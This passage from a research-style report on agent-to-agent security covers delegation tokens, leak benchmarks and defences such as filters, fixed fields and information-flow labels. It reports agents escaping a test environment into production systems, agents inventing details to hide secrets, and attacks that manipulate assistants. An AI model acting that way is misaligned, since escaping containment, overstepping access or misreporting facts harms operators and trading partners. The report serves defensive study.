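  "sub": "manufacturer",
  "aud": "freight-company",
  "scope": "read-shipping-date",
  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-sales-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "manufacturer-purchasing-agent"}
  }
}
```

Here "sub" is the subject, "aud" is the audience, and the nested "act" entries list the agents in the chain, with the current caller first. AGNTCY has published an example with the same nesting but does not yet issue such tokens.

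The choice of method affects how easily an agent can become a confused deputy, meaning that someone gets it to use its own authority for their purposes. Suppose the purchasing agent doubts that stock is tight and asks the supplier's agent which other valve deliveries are scheduled that week. The manufacturer has no right to know, but the supplier's agent can see all the supplier's shipments, so it asks the freight agent and reports the competitor's 6,000 valves. The freight agent correctly recognised the supplier but had no way to see that the request served the manufacturer. With the token described above, it could have seen this and refused.

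Delegation should also reduce authority at each hop. The Cloud Security Alliance proposes that each hop carry a signed record of who authorised whom, when and for what, and that permissions can only narrow. If P₀ is the set of actions the manufacturer allows its own agent, P₁ the set that agent passes to the supplier's agent, and P₂ the set the supplier's agent passes on, the rule is

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀.

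No agent in the chain can receive more of the manufacturer's authority than the one before it. However, this rule doesn't remove the authority the supplier's agent already has. If a narrow token fails and the agent retries with its service account, it can still become a confused deputy.

Token exchange is harder between companies than within one. AGNTCY points out that somebody has to register each agent with each partner, exchange a secret and keep it up to date. A manufacturer with 5 agents and 40 suppliers would need 200 registrations. A draft internet standard would let an agent identify itself with a web address its operator controls, where partners can find its public keys. This would remove the need to register in advance, but the partner would still have to decide what the agent may do. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login software, the US National Institute of Standards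 and Technology (NIST) regards delegation from one agent to a second and then a third as an open question.

The valve order probably doesn't need the full chain. The supplier has its own relationship with the freight company and is asking about its own shipment, so it can reasonably ask in its own name. Its agent should use a credential that covers only that shipment. Passing on the manufacturer's identity is worth the effort when the answer depends on the manufacturer's rights, for example if the freight company would charge the manufacturer's account.

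### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asked for comments on how companies should identify agents, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task. NIST drew on those comments in *Back to the Future*, the August post that began a series on the subject. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

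The August post argues that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents, and that existing standards can prevent many of them. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The purchasing agent would then no longer log in with an employee's password, and the supplier could tell its actions from the employee's. Kalyanasundaram (2026) also argues for extending existing standards to give agents their own identities.

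NIST also warns against long-lived credentials. An agent that exists for one task should have credentials that expire soon after the task ends. Tokens can require proof of possession, where the caller must show it holds a particular private key, so someone who copied a token from a log couldn't use it without the key. Access should be narrow, and each agent should delegate less authority than it has.

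Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears because people tire of repeated requests. NIST compares this fatigue with attacks in which criminals send login prompts until the user accepts one. A purchasing manager who gets 50 approval requests a day may click "allow" on a $138,000 order as quickly as on a request for a catalogue. Approval is therefore best kept for steps that commit money or disclose something sensitive.

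### Permission for one task

AGNTCY's task-based access control implements some of this. Administrators list the tools an agent may use and decide which calls need a person's approval. The system checks the rules at every call, so a change to them can take effect immediately. The manufacturer could let its agent request quotes freely but require approval for orders.

AGNTCY describes what it enforces today as standing authority, because the permissions belong to the agent and outlast any one task. Task-bound authority would cover one order from one supplier and end with that order. A2A provides part of the mechanism for this with its "auth required" state, which lets the freight agent pause its task if it needs approval to book air freight. The supplier's agent can then pause its own task, and so on until the request reaches a person. But A2A doesn't define what an approval covers, how long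 it lasts or how to withdraw it. An agent also can't assume that the approval applies to later messages in the same task.

Because A2A messages also don't name the operation they request, software can't check them against a list of permitted operations before an agent has interpreted them. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which callers declare the operation. Since a caller could lie, a declaration can only reduce what the caller is allowed to do. If the purchasing agent declares a request for a quote and then tries to place an order, the supplier's agent should refuse or ask for authorisation. The extension, the link between AGNTCY's approvals and A2A, and the format for a task-bound permission don't exist yet.

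To show why such limits matter, AGNTCY cites a security evaluation by OpenAI. Agents assigned to solve a security benchmark exploited an unknown software flaw, escaped their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AGNTCY argues that such breaches remain possible when authority is tied to the agent instead of the task. The case only partly supports this argument, because the agents escaped through a flaw rather than through permissions they had. NIST likewise warns that an agent with strictly limited access may still exploit vulnerabilities or use credentials it finds. Narrow permissions can reduce the damage, but companies also need to contain their agents and fix the flaws.

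### Graded permissions for personal agents

Often, either a company blocks a consumer's agent or the agent logs in as the user and can do everything the user can. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* describes a standard, nicknamed Poppy, that adds levels of access between these extremes. In its example, a hotel lets any agent search for rooms, but the user must sign in before an agent can see reservations and must approve a booking. Users normally sign in on the company's own page and choose whether the agent can view the account, make changes or both.

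A valve supplier could use similar levels. It might let any agent see the catalogue, let customers' agents see negotiated prices, and require a buyer's approval for orders. These levels limit what an agent can do with an account, but not what it reveals in conversation. A purchasing agent with permission only to view prices could still mention the date the factory stops.

The protocol also lets an agent sign in with the user's email address and password if the company permits it, although NIST warns against this kind of credential sharing. Supporting password sign-in may help attract companies with older login systems. NIST acknowledges that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

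### Accountability and privacy

Persistent identifiers make agents easier to hold accountable. If the freight agent uses the same identifier for months, the supplier can trace several wrong shipping dates to that agent and complain to its operator. SpruceID, which develops digital identity technology, wants logs that use cryptography to tie every action to an agent.

The same identifiers help companies track their customers. Suppose the purchasing agent asks three suppliers for 10,000 valves, and all three pass its identifier to the same freight company. The delegation tokens that protect against a confused deputy would then show the freight company that the three enquiries concern one order, and that the manufacturer is in a hurry. The Personal Agent Protocol raises a similar concern for consumers. Its sessions link a user's activity across a company's website, its other software interfaces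 and conversations with its agent, and the project promotes this as a way for companies to understand customer behaviour.

One compromise is to give an agent a different identifier for each partner and let a trusted party, such as a marketplace, keep the list that links the identifiers. The marketplace could reveal the operator's identity in a dispute. But it would then hold a sensitive record of who deals with whom, and an operator with a bad reputation could start again under a new identifier unless the marketplace prevented it. One of the standards SpruceID recommends supports selective disclosure, which would let an agent prove that it works for a registered company without naming the employee who gave the instruction.

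Companies and consumers probably need different kinds of identifiers. A supplier has to know which company will pay for the valves, so the company's identifier should be persistent, though those of its individual agents can expire after each task. A shop usually needs to know only that a consumer's agent represents the same customer as last time. Giving the customer a different identifier at each shop is enough for that, and makes it harder for shops to combine their records.

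## How much confidential information do agents reveal to one another?

An agent can disclose too much even when it knows exactly whom it is dealing with. In the valve order, the supplier's agent had correctly identified the manufacturer when it disclosed a competitor's purchase. Researchers have measured how often agents make such mistakes, and their results range from under 1% to over 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted as a leak and how hard they tried to cause one, so the figures mean little unless the reader knows how each study was run.

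### When is a disclosure a leak?

Most studies start from contextual integrity, the view that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of information ethics, set it out in 2004. On this view, no fact is private in itself. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee's medical appointment. The personnel department may need to know about it, but a colleague scheduling a meeting does not.

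Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transmission, meaning the terms on which the sender passes it on. The competitor's order for 6,000 valves took part in two flows:

| Parameter | The competitor places its order | The supplier's agent mentions the order |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The competitor | The supplier |
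| Recipient | The supplier | The manufacturer |
| Subject | The competitor | The competitor |
| Type of information | Buyer's name, product, quantity | Buyer's name, product, quantity |
| Condition of transmission | In confidence, to get the valves | None that the competitor agreed to |

The subject and the type of information are the same in both columns, but only the first flow is proper. The supplier's agent could also properly give the same details to the freight company, which needs them to deliver the goods, but the manufacturer only needed to know that stock was tight. A filter that treats the competitor's name the same way everywhere would therefore either block legitimate messages or let the leak through.

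Contextual integrity fits the factory's shutdown date less well. The date is the manufacturer's own information to share, and buyers often tell suppliers how urgent an order is. The harm is that revealing the date can weaken the manufacturer's bargaining position. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) says more generally that a purchasing agent's message can shift bargaining power if it hints at low inventory or a pressing deadline. The agent may still need the information to negotiate well, so withholding it from the agent isn't a complete solution.

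### Messages between agents and final outputs

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested whether agents within a single system leak confidential data. Its 1,000 tasks came from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task came with sensitive data, typically 29 fields, of which it required about 3. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegated work to a second agent. A run counted as a leak if a field outside the permitted set appeared, word for word or in paraphrase.

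Across 4,979 pairs of runs, the messages between the two agents leaked confidential information in 68.8% of cases, and their final outputs did in 27.2%. A single agent's final output did in 43.2%. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, information leaked earlier in the run but not in the final output, so an auditor who read only final outputs would have missed about six in ten of the two-agent runs that leaked.

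Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked confidential information in 28.1% of its messages between agents and 3.3% of its final outputs, while Mistral Large did so in 96.2% and 47.5%. Attacks made little difference, as messages leaked information in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with a strong one. The agents seem to have overshared because they delegated tasks by forwarding everything they had about them.

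The 68.8% figure is less reliable than one would expect from the number of runs. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in only 28 to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main test, but the main test's attack-free runs leaked just as often as its other runs. In another attack-free subset, final outputs even leaked more often than internal channels (48% against 31%). The rates evidently depend heavily on which tasks the researchers choose.

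Both agents also belonged to the same system, so the data had not left the organisation. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat this as a failure of data minimisation, which means sharing no more than a task requires, and do not claim that every case is a breach of confidentiality. The manufacturer's purchasing agent creates a risk when it forwards its whole order file to the manufacturer's own stock agent, but if it sends that file to the supplier's agent, the supplier learns the manufacturer's maximum price.

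### Several users, one system

PiSAs is closer to exchange between companies because its agents serve different people. Gupta and colleagues wrote 265 scenarios in which a team has to make a decision, such as whether to discharge a patient from hospital, and each member knows different facts. They labelled every fact by whether it should influence the decision and which members may see it. Every task could be solved correctly without improper disclosure.

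One study tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with strong instructions to protect privacy. When one agent held everyone's data, it used an average of 36.8% of the facts it should have left out. With one agent per person, the average fell to 26.4% if all messages went through a coordinator and to 19.0% if the agents contacted one another directly. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had lower rates than average in the direct arrangement, at 11.4% and 11.9%. These rates count a fact as leaked if it appeared in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run would be lower.

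Part of the improvement came from agents sharing less information of every kind. Fable 5.1 collected 98.7% of the facts it needed when it held all the data, but only 67.5% when it had to ask other agents for them.

The type of information mattered more than its sensitivity. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the single agent, personal facts unrelated to the task leaked in 0.2% of cases, private details attached to a useful fact in 35.7%, and facts that merely looked relevant in 42.9%. The competitor's name in the valve order was a private detail attached to the useful fact that stock was tight. Agents apparently have little trouble withholding information unrelated to the conversation, but most of what a business partner asks about is related to it.

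Giving GPT-5.6 Sol's agents both private and shared memory led them to send fewer messages and leak less in them. But the share of restricted facts that reached someone not permitted to see them rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the privacy instructions, because agents wrote those facts into the shared memory, which everyone could read. Companies that let their agents use a common memory service would face the same problem, and the readers would include outsiders.

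Benchmarks like this also depend on their labels. Human annotators agreed with the researchers on whether a fact was appropriate in 86.5% of cases, and on who should see it in 80.6%, so reasonable people disagree about some of what counts as a leak.

### Do agents tell other agents more than they tell people?

The leak rate in messages between agents might be high because models are less careful when they think no person will read the text. The AgentLeak team tested this in *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026). They gave four of the same models 222 scenarios with protected personal data and changed only the sentence that described the recipient and the format of the reply. A reply counted as a leak if it contained any protected item.

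| Recipient | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| An AI agent | 94.8% | 83.1% |

The rates are high because the researchers chose requests that would draw out protected data; with ordinary requests, the rate was 12%. The rate differed between recipients by 11.5 percentage points in plain text and by almost nothing in JSON. Structured formats may lead a model to consider each field separately, but the study doesn't establish why they helped.

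A follow-up with GPT-4o and 100 scenarios makes the finding less striking. The model disclosed an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary person, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent, and the difference between the engineer and the agent could easily be due to chance. A technical setting probably leads a model to disclose more, whether or not the recipient is a machine. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap in the main test, 23 points, but a controlled follow-up found no reliable effect for it. In the corporate scenarios, which are closest to the valve order, the models leaked to people and agents alike in more than 96% of plain-text replies. A company therefore has little reason to expect its purchasing agent to protect information better when dealing with a human salesperson.

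### Prompts, models and longer conversations

In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the memories of different invented people and had them talk to each other. The ten profiles averaged 147 personal facts each. Pairing them across 49 tasks, such as negotiating with a landlord, gave 4,410 combinations. The agent that opened the conversation ran on one of seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. The leak rate is the proportion of facts inappropriate to disclose that this agent stated in full.

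By this measure, the rates are low. With no privacy instructions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked about 1.6% of inappropriate facts in a one-turn conversation and 4.9% over six turns. Conversation length affected the models differently, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed below about 1% throughout.

The models that leaked less also tended to be less useful. Averaged over all prompts in the longer conversations, Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked 4.0% of inappropriate facts and shared 40.5% of those the task required. Llama 3.1 8B leaked 0.9% and shared 25.7%. None of the seven models combined high completeness with low leakage. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the two are structurally linked, but results from seven fairly small models are not enough to support that. In PiSAs, Fable 5.1 leaked less and gathered more information than several weaker models when agents contacted one another directly.

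Instructions clearly affected how much the agents leaked. A prompt that explained contextual integrity and told the agent to consider the sender, the recipient and the task reduced leaks by about 61%, with almost no loss of useful information. A prompt that stressed completing the task increased leaks by 39%, even though it also told the agent not to share anything private. A purchasing agent told to get the valves on time no matter what is under similar pressure to complete its task.

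Average leak rates stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% whichever model played the other agent. However, the partner models were cooperative and had nothing to gain from the first agent's secrets.

### Agents that work for different organisations

The most direct evidence on exchange between organisations comes from tests in which each agent has a different owner. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 scenarios in which agents of two organisations, such as a software company and its AI provider, have to produce a joint document or schedule. Each agent has private records and an explicit list of things it must not disclose. The researchers tested all 16 pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B.

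Both agents kept all their confidentiality rules in 66 to 76% of the exchanges, depending on the pairing. In the rest, at least one agent broke a rule it had been given in writing. Pairs finished the task without breaking any rules in only 6 to 60% of cases. About three-quarters of the worst violations came within an agent's first three messages, and Loose Lips also found that the leak rate per turn was highest in the first one or two turns. The purchasing agent in the valve order gave away the shutdown date in its second message.

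Confidentiality rules also led agents to make false statements. In a sample of failed tasks, Park and colleagues attributed 41% of the failures to agents that invented a detail when they weren't allowed to give the real one. A purchasing agent told to protect the shutdown date might write that the factory has enough valves to last until April. This would keep the date secret, but the supplier might then give another customer priority.

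These partners still shared a goal, whereas a supplier earns more if the manufacturer is desperate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tested agents against an opponent that benefits from what it learns. They define leakage as

L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the severity of secret i, from 1 to 3, and sᵢ is how much of it the opponent can recover from the agent's reply, from 0 to 1. Suppose the purchasing agent has two secrets of severity 3, its maximum price and the shutdown date. A reply that states the date and gives no hint of the price scores (3 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 0.5. If the agent writes that it needs the valves in the first week of March, a judge might consider the date two-thirds recoverable, and the score would be about 0.33.

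Llama 3.1 8B had an average score of 37%. The problem isn't confined to small models, since the much stronger GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget and required lease terms in a rental negotiation. The test opponent knew nothing about the other side beforehand. A real supplier could probably recover more, because it has years of the manufacturer's orders to compare a hint with.

It is unclear how much instructions help in such negotiations. *MAGPIE* (2025) reports that telling agents explicitly which information was private lowered leakage by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 61% reduction in *Loose Lips* is consistent with this, because it is relative to a rate of a few percent and so amounts to one or two percentage points.

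The studies differ in ways that rule out a single average:

| Study | Whom the agents work for | What the rate counts | Strongest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentLeak* | One system | Runs with at least one leak | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| *The Interlocutor Effect* | One system, with no live partner | Replies with at least one leak | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Gupta and colleagues | Colleagues in one organisation | Improper facts used or passed on in any of three runs | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 |
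| Sharma and colleagues | Two cooperative people | Improper facts stated in full | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-30B |
| Park and colleagues | Two organisations with a shared goal | Exchanges in which every rule was kept | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Two parties with opposed interests | Secrets an opponent can infer, by severity | GPT-5.5 |

All six studies use invented people or companies, and all use language models to judge whether a text reveals confidential information. The grading seems good enough for rough comparisons. An expert confirmed 94 of 100 leaks sampled from AgentLeak, and the graders in PiSAs agreed with the human majority on 88.7% of decisions. A bigger limitation is that none of the studies observed real companies' agents doing business. For the valve order, the results of Park and colleagues and Huang and colleagues deserve the most weight, and the PiSAs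 results are the best guide to what recent models do.

### Harmless answers that add up

An agent can follow every confidentiality rule and still help reveal a secret. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) distinguishes between what someone can deduce from one answer and what they can deduce only by combining several.

Suppose the manufacturer has forbidden all its agents to mention the shutdown date. The supplier's agent asks the purchasing agent how many valves the factory uses, so that it can suggest a delivery schedule, and learns that the figure is 500 a day, weekends included. It then asks the manufacturer's warehouse agent how much room there is for the delivery. The warehouse agent replies that it held 8,000 valves on the morning of 20 February and has space for 12,000 more. Both answers are normal in a business relationship. Together they give

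20 February + 8,000 / 500 days = 20 February + 16 days = 8 March.

The factory uses its last valve on 7 March and stops the next day. Neither of the manufacturer's agents could have detected the leak from its own conversation.

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested 119 scenarios in which several agents each held part of the data, so that no single agent could reveal the secret. In one example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another can match the same numbers to purchases, and a third has insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one.

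The attacker, Qwen3-32B, questioned the agents in turn. When the agents reasoned about each question using only their own data, they kept the secret safe in 31.1% of cases with Qwen3-32B, 34.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5% with GPT-5. Agents that tried to anticipate the questioner's purpose kept it safe much more often, though most of them also refused legitimate requests more often. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan of which questions to ask, so the results are close to a worst case. But a supplier that wants to know how urgent an order is would need little help to think of asking about stock and daily use.

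### What a refusal reveals

Refusing to answer can reveal the same secret. Suppose the purchasing agent accepts any delivery date that keeps the factory running and otherwise says it can't discuss the matter. The supplier's agent knows only that the shutdown will fall on one of the 16 days from 2 to 17 March.

1. It asks whether delivery on 9 March would be acceptable. The agent refuses, so the factory stops on 9 March or earlier.
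2. It asks about 5 March. The agent accepts, so the factory stops on 6 March or later.
3. It asks about 7 March. The agent accepts, which leaves 8 and 9 March.
4. It asks about 8 March. The agent refuses, so the factory stops on 8 March.

Each reply halves the number of possible dates, so four questions are enough for 16 dates. The agent never stated the date, but its refusals revealed it because they depended on what the date was. A refusal is safe only if the agent would have given the same reply whatever the date was, for instance by declining to discuss any date other than 1 March.

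An agent sometimes needs to hide that a secret exists, as well as the secret itself. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes a test in which an agent is selling a used car with an asking price of $15,000. The seller would accept $12,000, but the agent must not reveal this minimum or that there is one. The buyer first asks for the lowest price the seller would take. If the agent replies that it can't disclose the minimum, it keeps the number secret but confirms that the seller will go below $15,000.

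There is little evidence on how often an agent's refusals reveal confidential information. Patil and colleagues recorded whether the attacker ended up with the right answer, but they didn't separately measure what it learned from refusals.

### Who contacts whom, and when

Encryption hides a message's contents, but anyone who carries the message can usually still see its origin, destination, timing and length. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, tested what an observer could learn from these details alone. Dangol set up nine types of task using official A2A sample agents running on commercial models, then trained a program to recognise the type of task from the agents' traffic. The program was right in 67% of cases, compared with 11% for guessing. With only the first 30% of an exchange, it was right in 37% of cases.

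The program failed on combinations of agents that it hadn't seen in training, so an observer needs earlier examples of the same kind of task. Companies that place similar orders every month provide such examples. The observer also needs access to the traffic, which a few companies have. In a survey of 1,424 public MCP endpoints (the addresses at which agents reach tools), Cloudflare handled the incoming traffic for 42%, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together handled it for 75%. The survey didn't cover A2A agents or private connections between business partners.

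In the valve order, an observer might see the manufacturer contact the supplier, the supplier contact the freight company a few seconds later, and the freight company then contact an airline. An observer who had seen this sequence before could guess that an urgent shipment was on its way and reserve the remaining cargo space before the supplier did. In Dangol's test environment, a program that monitored only the traffic won nearly every such race. Disguising the traffic with padding and dummy messages can prevent this but uses extra bandwidth.

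Such measures do not hide the pattern from the companies that receive the messages. If the purchasing agent normally contacts a supplier once a month and now asks it for a quote three times in an hour, the supplier can tell that the manufacturer is in a hurry before the purchasing agent answers any questions about the deadline.

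## How can an agent limit what it shares and what happens to it next?

Telling an agent to keep something confidential reduces leaks but doesn't reliably prevent them. For stronger control, the operator can withhold data from the agent that talks to outsiders, restrict the format of messages, and check each message before it is sent. Once the data has left the operator's systems, the operator can control what happens to it only with the recipient's cooperation or special hardware.

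### Keeping secrets out of the conversation

An agent can't disclose information it never received. In the valve order, the supplier's sales agent named a competitor because it could read the order book. If another program had read the book and sent the sales agent only a notice that stock was limited, the agent would have had no name to disclose. The purchasing agent doesn't need the maximum price either. Ordinary software can store the $14 limit, compare each quote with it, and report only whether the agent may accept.

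The same principle applies to actions. Hylak describes a failure at Meta, where an AI support assistant would send a password reset for any account to whatever email address the user supplied. Hylak suspects that the assistant's reset tool let it choose the account. If the surrounding software had filled in the account instead, no message to the assistant could have changed which account was reset.

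Sometimes an agent needs only part of a fact. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter between a user's data and the assistant that talks to outside agents. The filter replaces a home address with "departing from the Paris area", and a list of medications with "has a food allergy" if the assistant only has to arrange meals. It never receives the outside agent's messages, so those messages can't make it release more. A language model writes the filter's rules beforehand by comparing harmless conversations with ones that contain attacks.

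Vaguer data can also make an agent worse at its job. Lahjouji and Colaco note that a transformation strong enough to protect data can also make the task fail. If the purchasing agent knows only that the factory needs the valves in March, it may accept delivery on 20 March, twelve days after the factory stops. The manufacturer would do better to keep the exact date in the software that holds the maximum price, and have that software check each proposed delivery date.

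### Fixed fields in place of free text

An agent is less likely to reveal a secret if its messages have no field that could hold it. The manufacturer could limit enquiries to a product number, a quantity, a delivery date and an address, and have software reject everything else. The purchasing agent then couldn't add that the factory stops on 8 March. The software has to restrict the values as well as the field names, because the agent could still write that sentence in a "notes" field that accepts any text. A structured format alone does little to prevent leaks, since the models that El Yagoubi and colleagues tested also leaked protected data in JSON.

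Abdelnabi and colleagues apply fixed fields to incoming messages, which protects the assistant from persuasion and hidden instructions:

1. A language model converts the outside agent's message into permitted fields, such as the price per night or the cancellation policy.
2. Ordinary software checks every entry. A room type must be on a list and a price must be a number. The software removes anything that doesn't fit.
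3. The software replaces names that no list could cover, such as those of hotels, with placeholders like "hotel_1". It restores them when the assistant replies.

They tested this together with the data filter against 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the success rate fell from 84% to 10% for attacks on private data and from 60% to 3% for attacks meant to manipulate the assistant's decisions. The assistants completed their tasks about as well as before, and sometimes better.

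The checks confirm that an entry has the right form, but not that it is true. If the freight agent reports that the port is closed until 10 March, the software will accept the report even if the port has reopened, because the status and date are in a valid form. Fixed fields can also exclude useful warnings, such as a supplier's notice that its new valves have a different thread. Abdelnabi and colleagues derive the fields from past conversations, so the rarest warnings are the most likely to be missing. This method suits repeat orders for standard parts better than a first negotiation over a custom part.

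Fixed fields also let an operator calculate how much an answer can reveal. A field with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits of information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among 16 dates carries at most four, which is why four yes-or-no questions were enough to find the shutdown date. An operator that limits the format must therefore limit the number of answers too.

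### Proving a fact without showing the data

An agent may have to support some fields with evidence. Before it reserves 10,000 valves, the supplier may want proof that the manufacturer can pay $138,000. If the purchasing agent only sends "Can pay: yes", the supplier has to take its word for it, but a bank statement would reveal the manufacturer's whole balance. Selective disclosure lets the agent prove that the manufacturer can pay and keep the rest private.

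In the simplest method, the bank signs a statement that the account holds at least $138,000, and the supplier checks the signature with the bank's public key. But the manufacturer has to ask for a new statement for every purchase, so the bank learns what sums the manufacturer is negotiating. In another common method, the bank signs a credential that contains a separate fingerprint of each field, and the manufacturer chooses which fields to show. The manufacturer can hide the account number this way, but it must show the balance in full or not at all.

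A zero-knowledge proof avoids this choice. It convinces the other side that a statement is true and reveals nothing more. A proof about a minimum balance can work as follows:

1. The bank locks the balance b into a commitment, C = gᵇhʳ. Here g and h are public values in a mathematical group, and r is a random number known only to the bank and the manufacturer. The supplier can't work out b from C, and the manufacturer can't later pretend that C contains a different balance. The bank signs C.
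2. The two agents agree on the sum t, here 138,000. Anyone can compute C / gᵗ = gᵇ⁻ᵗhʳ, which is a commitment to b − t, the money left after the purchase.
3. The purchasing agent proves that b − t fits into 32 binary digits, so that b − t = d₀ + 2d₁ + 4d₂ + … + 2³¹d₃₁. It makes a commitment to each digit and proves that each one is 0 or 1, without showing which.

If the balance were too small, b − t would be negative. Arithmetic in such a group wraps around at a very large number, so a negative result becomes a positive one too large to fit into 32 digits, and the proof fails.

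The supplier still has to trust the bank, its key and the software that checks the proof. The balance is only as recent as the bank's signature. A manufacturer with $138,000 could give valid proofs to ten suppliers on the same morning, so the bank or a gateway must reserve the money, as in Eberhardt and Habiba's design. The agent should use only the agreed total as t, because a supplier that can demand proofs for any sum can find the balance by repeatedly halving the range. Secure aggregation and differential privacy protect single records within combined results, so they are of little use for a single order.

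### Checking a message against the whole workflow

A message can have the right format and still be wrong for its recipient, or for someone further along. Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, extend contextual integrity from a single flow to the whole route that information will take. Their method, task-graph contextual integrity, starts from a plan of which agent will pass information to which. Before an item leaves the system's memory, a separate language model judges every step of the route. The system releases the item only if

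CI(e | D(v)) = 1 for every step e from u to v.

CI is the judge's verdict, where 1 means the step is appropriate, and D(v) is the record of what recipient v has already received. This record lets the judge notice when an item that is harmless on its own would reveal a secret if combined with what v already has.

The method has two modes. Suppose the supplier needs a drawing of the manufacturer's machine to check that the valves fit, and the supplier's agent will later write to the freight company, which shouldn't see the drawing. Full-Scope mode withholds the drawing from the supplier because one step of the route, the message to the freight company, is inappropriate. Auto-Region mode releases the drawing to the supplier and removes it from the message to the freight company. It splits that message into short claims, uses two small models to compare them with the protected item, and deletes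 any that match. If it can't safely separate the protected content from the rest, it blocks the message.

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 144 cases in healthcare, finance, personnel and everyday life. Each case has four agents, of which an attacker controls one or two. Their memory holds 30 items, and seven of these are enough to answer five multiple-choice questions. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agents and GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, the averages were:

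| Control | Improper disclosures per run | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 81.0% |
| Check only when an item leaves memory | 10.47 | 83.3% |
| Separate check at every transfer | 6.11 | 80.7% |
| Auto-Region | 1.49 | 80.0% |
| Full-Scope | 0.62 | 77.9% |

How much accuracy drops depends heavily on the judge. When Haiku also served as the judge, Full-Scope lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 62.2%, because it blocked much more of what the agents needed. The judge also used 133,000 to 145,000 tokens per run, which is a lot for a routine order. The gains may be smaller in practice, since the researchers wrote both the data and the rules that define a violation.

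The method needs one system to carry every message and control all access to memory, and the plan can't change during the task. The manufacturer doesn't have that control in the valve order. It may not know that the supplier will consult a freight company, and it can't install a filter between them. The method better suits an operator's own agents. For example, if a shared record showed that the purchasing agent had already told the supplier how many valves the factory uses each day, the judge could stop the warehouse agent from revealing the stock level.

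### Labels for parties that distrust each other

Ordinary access control determines whether the supplier can read a document, but not what the supplier does with its contents. An information-flow label addresses this by staying attached to the data and everything derived from it. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, designed such labels for parties that distrust each other and have no common authority.

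In their model, a label contains a separate policy for each owner of the data, which lists the readers that owner allows. A result computed from several pieces of data keeps all their policies, and only someone on every list may read it. Suppose the supplier combines the manufacturer's delivery dates with its own shipping plan:

| Data | Policy | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery dates | Manufacturer allows manufacturer, supplier | Manufacturer, supplier |
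| Shipping plan | Supplier allows supplier, freight company | Supplier, freight company |
| Combined schedule | Both policies apply | Supplier |

The last row is the intersection of the two lists: {manufacturer, supplier} ∩ {supplier, freight company} = {supplier}. The supplier may work with the combined schedule but can't send it to the manufacturer or the freight company.

An owner can relax its own policy, which Myers and Liskov call declassification. If the supplier adds the manufacturer to its list, the manufacturer may read the schedule. The freight company may read it only if the manufacturer adds the freight company to the other list, and the supplier can't do that for it. The label keeps the lists separate because storing only the final answer, "supplier", wouldn't show whose permission was missing.

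### What labels cost in language-model systems

Labels are harder to track through a language model than through ordinary code. A programmer can trace which variables affect a result, but any part of a model's context might affect its output. The safe rule is to give the output the strictest combination of all the labels in the context.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent answers emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see it, has asked about the figures. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply may go only to people allowed to see both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software stops the agent from sending it to Marco on its own. The same rule would stop a reply to Marco about something unrelated, such as lunch. As an agent reads more, it is allowed to write to fewer people,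 a problem researchers call label creep.

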